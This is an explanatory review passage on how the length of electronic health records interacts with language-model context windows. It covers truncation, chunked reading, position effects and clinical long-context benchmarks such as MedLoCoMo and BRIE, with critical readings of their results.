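The 1,000 Stanford patients on whose records Cahoon and colleagues ran TRACE had 435,797 notes, written between 1998 and 2025 and containing 1,570,831,445 characters. The researchers counted tokens only for the text that the program deleted, where 742,698,491 characters made 220,166,861 tokens, or about 3.4 characters per token. If the rest of the text has the same ratio, the average record is

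1,570,831,445 characters / 3.37 characters per token / 1,000 patients ≈ 466,000 tokens

spread over 436 notes of about 1,070 tokens each.

| Context window | Share of the average record that fits | Notes that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 7% | about 30 |
| 128,000 tokens | 27% | about 120 |
| 200,000 tokens | 43% | about 190 |
| 1 million tokens | 100% | all 436, with half the window to spare |

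A 128,000-token window would hold at most 27 percent of the group's text, and less if some records are too short to fill it. A million-token window holds the average record but not every record. A record three times the average length would lose more than a quarter of its text.

The count also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Cahoon and colleagues counted tokens with the tokenizer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Google estimates about four characters per token for its Gemini models, which would make the same average record 393,000 tokens.

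The n2c2 files are far shorter. The longest is about 15,000 tokens and fits in a 32,000-token window, so scores on that dataset don't measure the effects of truncation.

### The windows of current models

The leading models of late 2026 accept about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list 1,048,576 for Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for its two latest models.

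Notes can't fill all of that space. Gemini's limit covers the model's reasoning and answer as well as the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000, which leaves 128,000 for the output. Some models still in use have smaller windows. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.1 takes 200,000 tokens, and many small open models that a hospital could run on its own computers take 32,000 or 128,000.

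### What each way of cutting removes

Keeping only the newest notes suits questions about the present, but it removes facts recorded long ago that still hold, such as an old operation, the reaction behind an allergy entry, or the reason for a prescription. Seven of the thirteen n2c2 criteria accept evidence from any date, so this kind of truncation could turn a correct "met" into "not met" on any of them.

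Keeping only the oldest notes removes the current medicines, the latest laboratory values and any recent illness. This can happen by accident when a program joins notes in date order and passes on only the first part of the text. Losing the newest notes can also shift the date from which a model counts back. Wornow and colleagues took the date of the last note as the current date. With that rule, if the only note left for the invented aspirin patient were the cardiology letter of March 2022, the current date would become March 2022, and her heart attack "last month" would still count as recent almost two years later.

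If only two of her four notes fit, each rule loses a different answer.

| Notes kept | Does she take aspirin now? | Has she ever taken it to prevent a heart attack? |
|---|---|---|
| All four | No | Yes |
| Two newest | No | No evidence, since neither note mentions a heart attack |
| Two oldest | On hold in June 2023, nothing later | Yes |

The newest-first rule is less harmful than the percentages suggest, because doctors paste old history into new notes. Removing duplicates before cutting can undo that protection. TRACE keeps the earliest copy of a repeated passage, which is the one the newest-first rule drops. In the earlier fish oil example, only the February 2023 note still lists supplements after deduplication, so keeping just the two newest notes removes every mention of them. A program could avoid this by working backwards from the newest note and keeping the latest copy of each passage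 until it reaches the limit.

A token limit rarely falls exactly between two notes. If a program cuts the end of a note, it removes the part where doctors usually put their conclusions, such as the plan in a progress note or the "impression" in a radiology report. If it cuts the beginning, it removes the date and the note type, and the model can no longer place the remaining text in time. Some researchers shorten notes on purpose. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a set of test questions about long patient histories, describes giving a model at most eight shortened radiology notes per admission when preparing its material, with the full set of documents as a backup.

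Software between the researcher and the model may trim a long prompt, and the researcher can't tell from the reply that half the notes are missing. An error message is safer because the researcher then knows that the prompt was too long. In *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a developer reports that Google's service rejected prompts above 131,072 tokens, although the documented limit was 1,048,576.

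Chat applications can have smaller context windows than the models they run. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists chat windows of 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, 500,000 for Opus 4.8, and 200,000 for models it doesn't name. Android Authority has criticised Google for not being open about the difference between the context windows of the Gemini models and the Gemini chat application. Researchers who send prompts by program can check for silent truncation by comparing the prompt's token count with the number of tokens the service reports reading.

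Cost can limit a prompt to fewer tokens than the window allows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, which doubles for the whole prompt once it exceeds 272,000 tokens. Reading the average Stanford record once would cost $9.32, compared with $2.72 for a prompt cut to 272,000 tokens. If that cut kept the newest notes, it would remove old facts, as any newest-first rule does, but it would affect more patients than a cut at the window limit. The average record fits in the window, yet it would lose 42 percent of its text. Cahoon and colleagues found it too expensive to have a language model read every record in their larger patient groups, so they trained classifiers on the newest 32,000 tokens instead.

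Cost is becoming a weaker reason to truncate notes. OpenAI's latest top model costs $8 per million new tokens and $0.40 per million tokens it has already processed and stored. At those prices, asking thirteen separate questions about the average record would cost about $7 with storage and $48 without.

### Reading the whole record in parts

A researcher can avoid cutting off notes by splitting the record into batches that each fit the window and having the model read them in turn. Cahoon and colleagues did this when a patient's notes overflowed Gemini's window, starting with the oldest batch. The model received its previous answers with each new batch and changed them only on clear evidence.

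The prompt did not allow explanations, so the model passed each answer to the next batch without a date, quotation or reason. This can lose evidence that is split between two batches. Suppose the two signs of heart disease that ADVANCED-CAD requires fall in different batches. The model answers "not met" after the first batch. In the second, it sees only that answer and the other sign, so the answer remains "not met".

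The method can also preserve a mistake. If the model reads "possible hepatitis C" as a diagnosis in the first batch, the answer "yes" stands until a later note clearly contradicts it, and doctors seldom write about a disease that the patient never had. Passing on the evidence with the answer would help with both problems:

```
Advanced coronary disease: not met so far (1 of 2 signs)
  Heart attack, February 2022 (cardiology letter, March 2022)
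```

Cahoon and colleagues did not test such a form.

The other approach is to summarise each part separately and answer the question from the combined summaries. The model can process the parts at the same time, and a mistake in one does not spread to the next. But a general summary is written before the question is known, and it can easily leave out small facts such as a supplement or a single laboratory value. *Universal Abstraction*, described earlier, avoids this by extracting facts for one question at a time, but it has to reread every note for each question. Combining summaries can also make one event look like several. If three summaries mention the same heart attack without its date, the combined text may appear to describe three heart attacks.

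### The MedLoCoMo benchmark

*MedLoCoMo* tests whether models can use a history covering many hospital stays. It contains 100 patients from MIMIC-IV, chosen partly because they had many admissions. For each admission, a large Qwen model turned the discharge summary, radiology reports and coded data into an invented conversation between the patient and a doctor. Each patient's conversations were then joined in date order. The joined histories average 29.7 admissions and 74,512 tokens, and the longest has 156,528 tokens.

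The same model wrote the questions. Some concern a single admission, such as why doctors stopped a blood thinner for a few days. Others require evidence from at least two admissions, such as how a condition progressed or how often something happened. A third group can't be answered from the history, and the correct reply is to say so. Reviewers checked about 50 conversations and 300 questions and found no faults.

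The benchmark also tested mem0, a method that reads the history in order, part by part, and keeps a store of facts that it can revise. Google's Gemma3-27B answered 42.6 percent of the answerable questions correctly with this store and 33.9 percent with the full history. The smaller Gemma3-4B scored 32.3 percent with the store and 18.6 percent with the full history. Its score with the store fell to 22.2 percent when mem0 could add facts but not revise them. Most of the histories fit in Gemma's 128,000-token window, so truncation can explain only a small part of these gains. Ordinary keyword search did nearly as well as mem0 for the larger model, at 41.3 percent.

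### Five strategies compared

Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, used MedLoCoMo to compare five ways of fitting a long history into a prompt. They put 1,000 questions to four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Of the questions, 714 were answerable and 286 were not. The strategies were:

- Full: the whole history, cut to the model's window if it did not fit.
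- Recent: the newest admissions, up to 7,000 tokens.
- Episodic: short overlapping passages (chunks) from the original text, ranked by similarity to the question, up to 7,000 tokens.
- Semantic: facts that a small model had extracted beforehand, at most ten per admission, ranked and limited in the same way.
- Hybrid: a mixture of chunks and extracted facts within the same limit.

Another model, Google's Gemma4-26B, judged whether each answer matched the reference. A second judge agreed with it 78.7 percent of the time, so small differences in the scores mean little. The general ranking of the strategies was the same under both judges. The table shows the percentage of answerable questions that each model got right.

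| Strategy | Qwen3-8B (32,000-token window) | Mistral-7B (32,000) | Llama-3.2-3B (128,000) | GLM-4-9B (128,000) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 56.9 | 7.0 | 52.1 | 63.3 | 44.8 |
| Recent | 40.8 | 56.9 | 35.2 | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| Episodic | 64.3 | 67.4 | 51.5 | 64.3 | 61.9 |
| Semantic | 53.8 | 57.6 | 41.6 | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| Hybrid | 65.8 | 66.9 | 54.1 | 65.4 | 63.1 |

The averages make the full history look much worse than it was. Mistral produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions with the full history, and Akinrele and colleagues counted every failure as wrong. Without Mistral, average accuracy is 57.4 percent for the full history, 60.0 percent for episodic and 61.8 percent for hybrid.

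The remaining gap was largest with Qwen, whose smaller window cut the most text. Hybrid beat the full history by 9 points with Qwen but by only 2 points with Llama and GLM-4. Akinrele and colleagues estimated the average history at 35,000 tokens, less than half of *MedLoCoMo*'s own count. If the benchmark's count is right and the two counts differ by the same ratio for every patient, even the shortest history has about 43,000 tokens, so Qwen never received a complete one. This suggests that truncation caused much of the loss, though the models differ in other ways and the experiment did not isolate the cause.

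The semantic method scored about 12 points below the episodic method with the same token limit. Its extraction step had reduced each admission, about 56 turns of conversation, to at most ten facts without access to the question, which is the weakness of summarising in parts.

Akinrele and colleagues also grouped the answerable questions by how many admissions lay between the evidence and the end of the history. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each group.

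| Model | Recent, evidence 0–2 admissions back | Recent, 21 or more back | Best strategy, 21 or more back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 36.1 | 61.1 (hybrid) |
| Mistral-7B | 91.9 | 53.8 | 62.8 (episodic) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.3 | 31.7 | 50.3 (hybrid) |
| GLM-4-9B | 83.8 | 39.8 | 59.6 (hybrid) |

Keeping only the newest admissions worked well when the evidence was recent and lost 38 to 48 points when it was old. The values in the first column are all multiples of 1/37, so they are probably based on few questions. A regression on distance was less clear. For three of the four models, accuracy with episodic also fell as the evidence got older, and the decline with recent was significantly steeper only for Llama. The limit may explain this. It held about six admissions on average, so accuracy with recent would drop sharply at that point and then stay flat, a pattern that a regression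 assuming a steady decline fits poorly.

The models still answered a third to a half of the most distant questions correctly from the newest admissions alone. This may be because patients with thirty admissions often have the same problem many times, questions about several admissions may have some of their evidence in a recent one, and a model can guess from general medical knowledge. The models' citations support this explanation. When given only the newest admissions, they cited only 11 percent of the admissions that contained the evidence, yet 44 percent of their answers were correct. A truncated prompt can therefore produce plausible, even correct, answers that the supplied text does not support, which makes the missing notes hard to notice.

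### When the answer is not in the history

If truncation removes the evidence needed to answer a question, the model should reply that the supplied notes do not contain the answer. MedLoCoMo tests this ability with unanswerable questions, which are harder than questions whose evidence is simply missing because they are built around similar events in the patient's history. The table shows how often each model correctly declined to answer, in percent.

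| Strategy | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | GLM-4-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.8 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| Recent | 8.7 | 59.1 | 21.3 | 33.6 | 30.7 |
| Episodic | 15.7 | 48.6 | 27.3 | 23.1 | 28.7 |
| Semantic | 18.5 | 62.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 33.5 |
| Hybrid | 19.6 | 47.6 | 25.9 | 30.8 | 30.9 |

Every strategy did badly, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of strategy. Mistral scored highest with every strategy, which raises all the averages, but the full-history average only slightly because most of its replies failed there. Its results are also odd on LongMemEval, a test built from everyday conversations. The recent strategy was Mistral's best of the five, at 66.4 percent, but scored between 7.6 and 16.0 percent with the other three models.

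Stronger models reject unanswerable questions far more reliably. *MedLoCoMo* reports that, when given the full history, GPT-5.1 rejected 90.2 percent and Qwen3.5-27B 92.3 percent. Results from small models are therefore a poor guide to how a leading model would handle a truncated record, but they are relevant to hospitals that run small models on their own computers to keep patient data in-house.

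Real notes may also produce different results, because the invented conversations lack the pasted passages, templates and imported lists found in hospital records. Pasted history could help the recent strategy by repeating old facts in new notes, but near-identical copies could fill the 7,000 tokens available to the episodic strategy.

Every MedLoCoMo history fit in GPT-5.1's 400,000-token window, so no text was truncated. The model correctly answered 88.4 percent of the answerable questions about a single admission, but only 39.9 percent of those that needed evidence from several admissions.

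## When the notes fit but the model misses facts: length and position effects

Every MedLoCoMo history fit in GPT-5.1's context window, so truncation cannot explain the model's errors there. A model can fail to use a fact in its prompt because the prompt is long, because of where the fact appears, or because the prompt contains similar text.

### How attention spreads over a long prompt

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes each token by drawing on the tokens before it, through a calculation called attention. The model gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches what the current token needs, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

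weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The model blends information from all the tokens in proportion to their attention weights. If the question is about the latest HbA1c, the tokens of that result should get high weights and those of a physiotherapy note should get low ones.

Because the weights add up to 1, every added token reduces the weight on the others. The table uses invented scores to show how much weight is left for the needed result. Ordinary text scores 0, and the needed result scores either 8 or 16. An old HbA1c result scores one point less than the needed one because it looks almost the same.

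| Other text in the prompt | Weight if the needed result scores 8 | Weight if it scores 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary tokens | 37% | 99.9% |
| 466,000 ordinary tokens | 0.6% | 95% |
| 5,000 ordinary tokens and 10 old results | 16% | 21% |
| 466,000 ordinary tokens and 10 old results | 0.6% | 21% |

If the needed result scores 8, length alone leaves it with little weight. If it scores 16, half a million tokens of ordinary text have little effect, but ten old results still take almost four fifths of the weight. The split between the new result and the old ones depends only on the difference between their scores, so getting better at spotting HbA1c results in general does not help a model pick the right one.

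Real transformers run many of these calculations in parallel and repeat them over dozens of layers, so they can match a value with its date before they answer. The example shows only why similar text should be harder for a model to handle than length alone. Chan and colleagues' error counts for MedCache fit this: a model reading the raw history erred more often by using outdated evidence than by missing evidence.

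Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, classified 81 wrong answers that a small open model gave to questions about patient records. In 64 percent of them, the model reasoned correctly from the wrong sentence and gave a plausible answer. It declined to answer only once. Each prompt held only about 25 sentences, so similar text can mislead a weak model even when the input is short.

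### The original experiments

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle* (2024). *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes their two experiments. In one, they gave models a general-knowledge question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In the other, the model had to return the value stored under a given key in a long list of keys and values.

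Accuracy was highest when the needed text was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. Basu puts the drop at 15 to 25 percentage points. No model did equally well at every position. Only the position changed, while the question and documents stayed the same, so position must have caused the difference.

*HELMET* (2024) found a different pattern in longer inputs. It placed the needed fact at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start, although some, including Llama 3, still did better with one at the start. For a long record, "weaker on older text" may therefore be a better description than "lost in the middle".

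Basu calls the U shape a fundamental property of attention, but the formula above contains no term for position. Transformers receive information about word order separately and learn in training how to use it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that ordinary training doesn't adequately teach models that any part of a long input may matter. To test this, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on artificial questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens within inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They report that this greatly reduced the model's tendency to miss information in the middle. If training can do that, newer models may not have the same weakness.

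### Which notes fall in the middle

When a researcher joins notes in date order, the oldest come first and the newest last, usually followed by the question. The middle of the text often doesn't match the middle of the patient's history, because hospital stays produce far more notes than clinic visits.

An invented patient has 20 clinic letters from 2015 to 2018, one long hospital stay in 2019, and 20 more letters from 2020 to 2024. If each letter has 1,000 tokens and the stay has 74,000, the average that Myers and colleagues found, the stay fills the record from about the 18 percent mark to the 82 percent mark. The whole middle of the prompt then covers a few weeks in 2019, which may include the operation or drug reaction that decides whether the patient can join a trial.

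For the invented aspirin patient, the two middle notes are the discharge summary that put aspirin on hold and the letter that allowed her to restart it. If a model missed both, it would still have the order to start aspirin and the January 2024 medication list that includes it. The only evidence that she wasn't taking aspirin would be the family doctor's remark that she never went back on it "after the ulcer", and none of the other notes it used would mention an ulcer.

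As with truncation, copy-forward offers some protection by repeating old facts near the end, unless a program has removed the later copies.

### MedOdyssey: single facts hidden in medical text

*MedOdyssey* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of position and length in medical text by inserting a short new fact into a long document and asking the model a question about that fact. It used 20 facts, seven lengths from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens and five insertion depths, for 700 trials per language. The English documents were clinical guidelines, and the Chinese ones came from a classic work on herbal medicine. Half of the facts were medical, and the other half came from a video game, so that models could not know them from training.

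The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English at each depth, averaged over lengths of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, for the three models that scored well.

| Model | Start | 25% | Middle | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89 | 85 | 83 | 87 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 88 |
| Moonshot-v1 | 76 | 58 | 57 | 56 | 64 |

Only Moonshot-v1, a Chinese model from 2023, showed a clear U shape, with more correct answers when the fact was near the start or end of the prompt than in the middle. OpenAI's two models did about equally well wherever the fact was. As the prompt grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4 fell from 87 to 78 correct answers out of 100, and Moonshot-v1 fell from 82 to 22.

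Several other models scored close to zero. Fan and colleagues accepted only exact matches and attribute most of the zeros among open models to answers in the wrong format, so those scores are poor evidence of how well the models read.

This was an easy version of the task because a fact about a video game stands out in a clinical guideline. In a second test, closer in difficulty to reading patient records, models read a story with penguin counts scattered through it and had to list the counts in order. In one version, the story included corrections to the counts, much as a later note corrects an earlier one. On that version, ten models together gave one correct answer out of a possible 140.

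In another test, models answered 100 questions about patient cases from a Chinese medical forum. GPT-4o got 71 right and GPT-4 got 70, but no other model got more than 33. All these models are at least two years old, and the scores are useful mainly as history. They show that by 2024 the strongest models could already find an isolated fact almost anywhere in 128,000 tokens.

### All the notes or only the relevant ones

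AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Medical Question Answering*, tested four open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 or 32 billion parameters, on four sets of questions about MIMIC patients, using real hospital notes. To measure how much the rest of the record hurt performance, they had each model answer once with all the patient's notes and once with only the relevant ones. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the four, graded all the answers, including its own.

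The table gives correctness scores, out of 100, for the two datasets with the longest records. Questions in EHRNoteQA often require several discharge summaries, and the full set of notes averages 9,000 tokens. Questions in EHR-DS-QA usually require one note, and the full set of notes averages 46,000 tokens.

| Model | EHRNoteQA, all notes | EHRNoteQA, relevant notes | EHR-DS-QA, all notes | EHR-DS-QA, relevant notes |
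|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5 | 74.4 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 72.6 | 70.7 | 59.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.9 | 76.0 | 57.2 | 59.1 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 75.5 | 82.0 | 57.7 | 61.3 |

Extra notes lowered the score in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 2 to 8 points. The largest losses were on EHRNoteQA, although its records are much shorter, so length alone explains the losses poorly. Surrounding text seems to lower scores more on questions that combine several documents than on questions that need one fact, though the two sets also differ in quality and in how researchers wrote the questions. AlMannaa and colleagues found ambiguous or inconsistent reference answers in all four sets, especially EHR-DS-QA.

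On the two datasets with short records (4,000 to 6,000 tokens on average), leaving out irrelevant notes changed the score by less than one point in seven of eight comparisons. This suggests that irrelevant text would do little harm on n2c2, whose files average about 5,300 tokens.

The format of the question also matters. On EHRNoteQA's multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-32B scored 91.0 percent with all the notes and 90.3 percent with only the relevant ones, so the 8-point loss disappeared. This is partly because the answer choices give hints. With no notes at all, the model still picked the right answer 58 percent of the time.

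AlMannaa and colleagues also tried retrieval on records longer than 8,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B on EHR-DS-QA, all six retrieval settings scored 1 to 10 points higher than the full record. On the multiple-choice questions of EHRNoteQA, the full record scored 89.8 percent and the retrieval settings scored between 77.9 and 91.7 percent. They did not vary where the needed fact was, so their results can't show whether models missed facts more often in some parts of the record than in others.

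### Basu's test on MedAlign

Basu looked for position effects in real patient records using MedAlign (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 983 instructions for 275 Stanford patients, whose records average about 78,000 tokens. Clinicians wrote the instructions and reference answers.

Basu searched each record for the reference answer and noted how far along the timeline it appeared, from 0 percent (the oldest entry) to 100 percent (the newest). This worked for 270 patient-question pairs. Basu then compared the answers of six systems, three GPT-4 set-ups and three small open models from 2023, across ten equal parts of the timeline.

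Accuracy was highest, at 59.5 percent, when the answer was 20 to 30 percent of the way through the input, and lowest, at 37.6 percent, when it was 70 to 80 percent of the way through. Basu describes this as a U-shaped curve with a gap of 21.9 points.

The numbers do not support that description. Basu defines the middle as the stretch from 30 to 70 percent, and both the best and the worst tenth lie outside it. Average accuracy was only 2 points lower in the middle (43.2 percent) than elsewhere (45.2 percent). A low point near the newest notes also differs from the results in *HELMET*, where models did best on the latest text.

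The 21.9-point gap could easily be chance. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two tenths, 46.3 to 71.0 and 23.2 to 52.5, overlap. Their widths imply a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 7 points per tenth. If true accuracy were the same throughout the record, the best and worst of ten such estimates would still differ on average by

3.08 × 7 ≈ 22 points

where 3.08 is the expected range of ten random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. Basu's interval for the gap, 17.7 to 45.2 points, excludes zero, but a gap between the highest and lowest of ten numbers can't be negative, so even pure noise would give an interval above zero.

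Basu adds that the pattern was the same for all six systems, but this is weaker support than it seems because all six answered the same questions. If the questions whose answers fell in the 70 to 80 percent range happened to be hard, all six would do badly there. Liu, Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the same document to different positions. Basu left each answer where it was and so compared different questions.

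The scoring adds more doubt because Basu graded free-text answers by how many words they shared with the reference. In a later experiment in the same paper, one method scored 9.6 percent on a similar word-overlap measure but 1.2 percent with a model as judge.

Missing text may also explain some of the pattern. The records averaged 78,000 tokens and the systems could take at most 32,000, so more than half of an average record would not fit. In describing the experiment, Basu doesn't say which part of each record the original runs kept. If they kept the oldest notes, the prompts would have lacked most answers from late in the timeline, and accuracy would be high early and low later, roughly as Basu found. If they kept the newest notes, the peak at 20 to 30 percent would be hard to explain, because those answers would usually have been missing.

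Fleming and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell by 8.3 percent when they cut its input from 32,000 to 2,000 tokens, which suggests that having less of the record did harm. Basu cites this as a drop "with context length", a phrase that wrongly implies the longer input was worse.

Basu also argues that most clinical facts are at risk because 67.8 percent of the reference answers lie between the 10 and 90 percent marks of the timeline. An even spread would put 80 percent of them there, so the answers cluster near the two ends.

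### Basu's proposed remedies

Basu tested two ways of limiting the effect of irrelevant text on a model. One was a differential transformer, which calculates two sets of attention weights and subtracts a share of one from the other. This is meant to cancel the weight that irrelevant tokens receive. Basu compared it with ordinary attention at predicting abnormal laboratory results from coded hospital data, a task that did not involve finding facts in notes. The differential transformer raised AUROC from 0.764 to 0.824 for anaemia and from 0.573 to 0.615 for high potassium, but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.731 for low sodium and from 0.880 to 0.865 for low platelets.

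The other remedy is a small program that picks 20 sentences for each question. With these sentences and the five latest entries, Qwen2.5-7B answered 25.3 percent of 83 questions correctly. It answered 3.6 percent correctly when given as much of the record as fit in 16,384 tokens, and at most 3.6 percent with standard retrieval.

These results are hard to interpret. When Basu gave the model the sentence that contained the answer, along with the five latest entries, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time. It did better with the program's choices, even though these usually left out that sentence. Basu concludes that sentences relevant to the question help the model reason, but unreliable grading or unreliable labels for the "right" sentence are at least as likely an explanation.

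The experiment also did not reproduce the middle effect. With the full record, the model answered 2 of 30 questions correctly when the answer was in the middle and 1 of 53 when it was elsewhere. Three correct answers are too few to support any pattern, and results from a model this weak can't show how a strong one would handle a long record.

### BRIE: how the questions were made

The most informative clinical test so far is BRIE, the benchmark in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*. It uses real Stanford notes, with much longer records than n2c2, and evaluates more recent models than any of the tests above. Its questions imitate those a doctor would ask about a patient's history when admitting them to hospital.

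The researchers built it as follows:

1. They selected adults with at least 100 notes before their latest hospital admission.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted short dated facts from all the earlier notes and removed duplicates. For facts that contradicted each other, it kept both.
3. The same model read the facts and the admission note and drafted 15 questions per patient with answers. The admission note showed which questions mattered, but every answer had to come from the earlier facts.
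4. The model kept the ten best questions for each patient, which made 750.
5. Fifteen physicians checked the questions and answers against the chart, with two physicians for each question.

After the researchers removed questions with incomplete reviews, 675 remained, covering 68 patients and 63,878 notes. The median patient had 400 notes and the largest record had 9,319. Reviewers judged 84 percent of the questions clinically relevant and 92 percent of the answers consistent with the chart. The researchers then kept the 508 relevant questions whose answers at least one reviewer accepted as complete and correct. Both reviewers accepted the answer for only 308 of them.

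Of the 508 questions, 276 concern a single event and 232 require facts from several visits. A typical answer contains five facts. The researchers measured how far back a model must read, using the latest mention of each fact so that copied text didn't exaggerate the distance. The oldest fact needed was a median of 38,000 tokens before the admission, and for 63 questions it was more than 180,000 tokens back.

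### BRIE: what the models found and missed

Nine models answered the questions. The main score is fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. In the table, "newest notes" means as many notes as the model's window could hold, starting with the most recent. This was the whole record for some patients and part of it for others. Retrieval by meaning gave each model the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question, about 50,000 tokens in total.

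| Model | Most text it could receive (tokens) | Newest notes | Newest 180,000 tokens | Retrieval by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 925,000 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 950,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 262,000 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 224,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 224,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 212,000 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
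| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 150,000 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 262,000 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 950,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Even the best result left out a fifth of the facts. Nearly all the errors were omissions. In a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2 percent of the facts the models gave. A missing fact is harder for a clinician to notice than an invented one, because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

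The strong models with million-token windows had slightly higher recall when they received more text. Raising the limit from 180,000 tokens to the whole window improved recall by about 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.02 for Claude Opus 4.7. The added length seems to have harmed these two models' recall little, or less than the extra notes helped it.

By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheap and much weaker model, had a recall of 0.43 with the newest notes and 0.62 with retrieved passages. Retrieval shortens the input and raises the share of relevant text, and this result doesn't show which change helped. It does show that a model with a large context window can't necessarily use all the text that fits in it.

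For the other eight models, retrieval changed recall by between −0.01 and +0.07. It was also much cheaper; the researchers estimated that a question to Claude Opus 4.7 cost $0.25 with retrieved passages and $5.00 with a full window. Ordinary keyword search did worse than supplying the newest notes for every model except Flash Lite. Letting the two Claude models search the record themselves with tools also did worse than supplying the newest notes, by 0.08 for Opus and 0.04 for Haiku.

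### Old evidence and evidence from several visits

When a question needed a fact from more than 180,000 tokens back, average recall was 0.16 lower with the newest notes and 0.25 lower with the 180,000-token limit. Recall did not drop significantly with retrieval.

With the 180,000-token limit, truncation caused the drop, since the oldest fact needed was not in the prompt. The 0.16 average is harder to interpret because it mixes facts that a model overlooked with facts it never received. Six of the nine models had windows of 272,000 tokens or less, so many of the old facts were missing from their prompts too. The three models with million-token windows received most of the old facts but not all, since the most distant was 7.2 million tokens back.

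In every set-up, recall was lower for questions that required several visits than for single-event questions. The gap was 0.12 with the newest notes, 0.13 with retrieval by meaning and 0.20 when the Claude models searched the record themselves. With the newest notes, recall was also lower for questions about other illnesses (0.68) and the course of a disease (0.67) than for questions about scans and diagnostic tests (0.76 each). A scan usually has one report, while dozens of notes may describe the same chronic illness.

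The researchers' examples show how a fact can be in the prompt and still go missing. They attribute these three errors by Claude Opus 4.7 to duplicated text and unclear dates:

- A patient had a cough and shortness of breath. Reading the newest notes, the model missed a 2019 lung function test that showed severe airflow obstruction.
- Asked about the latest bone marrow biopsy, it made contradictory statements about whether the biopsy existed.
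- Asked about the latest urinary infection, it merged separate admissions and omitted the culture report that named the bacterium.

With retrieved passages, the same model found the right information in all three cases. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a question about a patient's history of pancreatitis. It reported the episodes of December 2020 and May 2022 but left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the enzyme that usually signals the disease was normal. A doctor who read that answer might give too much weight to the raised enzyme.

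### How much to trust the BRIE scores

Some of the missing facts may not be real omissions. A question such as "What is the patient's cardiac history?" has several reasonable answers that differ in detail and time span. For 87 questions, the researchers wrote additional acceptable answers, which physicians checked, and scored each model against whichever answer its response matched best. Average recall rose by 0.12. This is the most generous way to score, so true recall probably lies between the original and the higher figure.

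The grading was also imperfect. A small Gemini model decided whether each reference fact appeared in the answer. Its agreement with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.51 and 0.60, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.61. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts and wrote the questions. A fact it overlooked in the notes can't appear in any reference answer, so BRIE may leave out some of the facts that are hardest to find. Building the benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't give that model an obvious advantage, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher.

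The results were similar on new patients. The researchers generated 1,000 more questions from 2026 admissions without clinician review, and Qwen 3.5 27B scored 0.70 on them, compared with 0.73 on the original set.

All the patients came from one health system and had complex illnesses. The questions also ask for a full account, while an eligibility criterion usually depends on one or two facts. A model could omit a fifth of a patient's cardiac history and still correctly answer whether the patient had a heart attack in the past six months, or the missing fifth could include that heart attack. Recall averaged over all facts can't distinguish these cases.

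### What carries over to the newest models

The strongest models tested in BRIE are already out of date, and none of the clinical tests described here includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. In 2024, GPT-4 and GPT-4o could almost always find one distinctive fact in a long input, at least up to 128,000 tokens, so the newest models are unlikely to miss such a fact because of its position alone.

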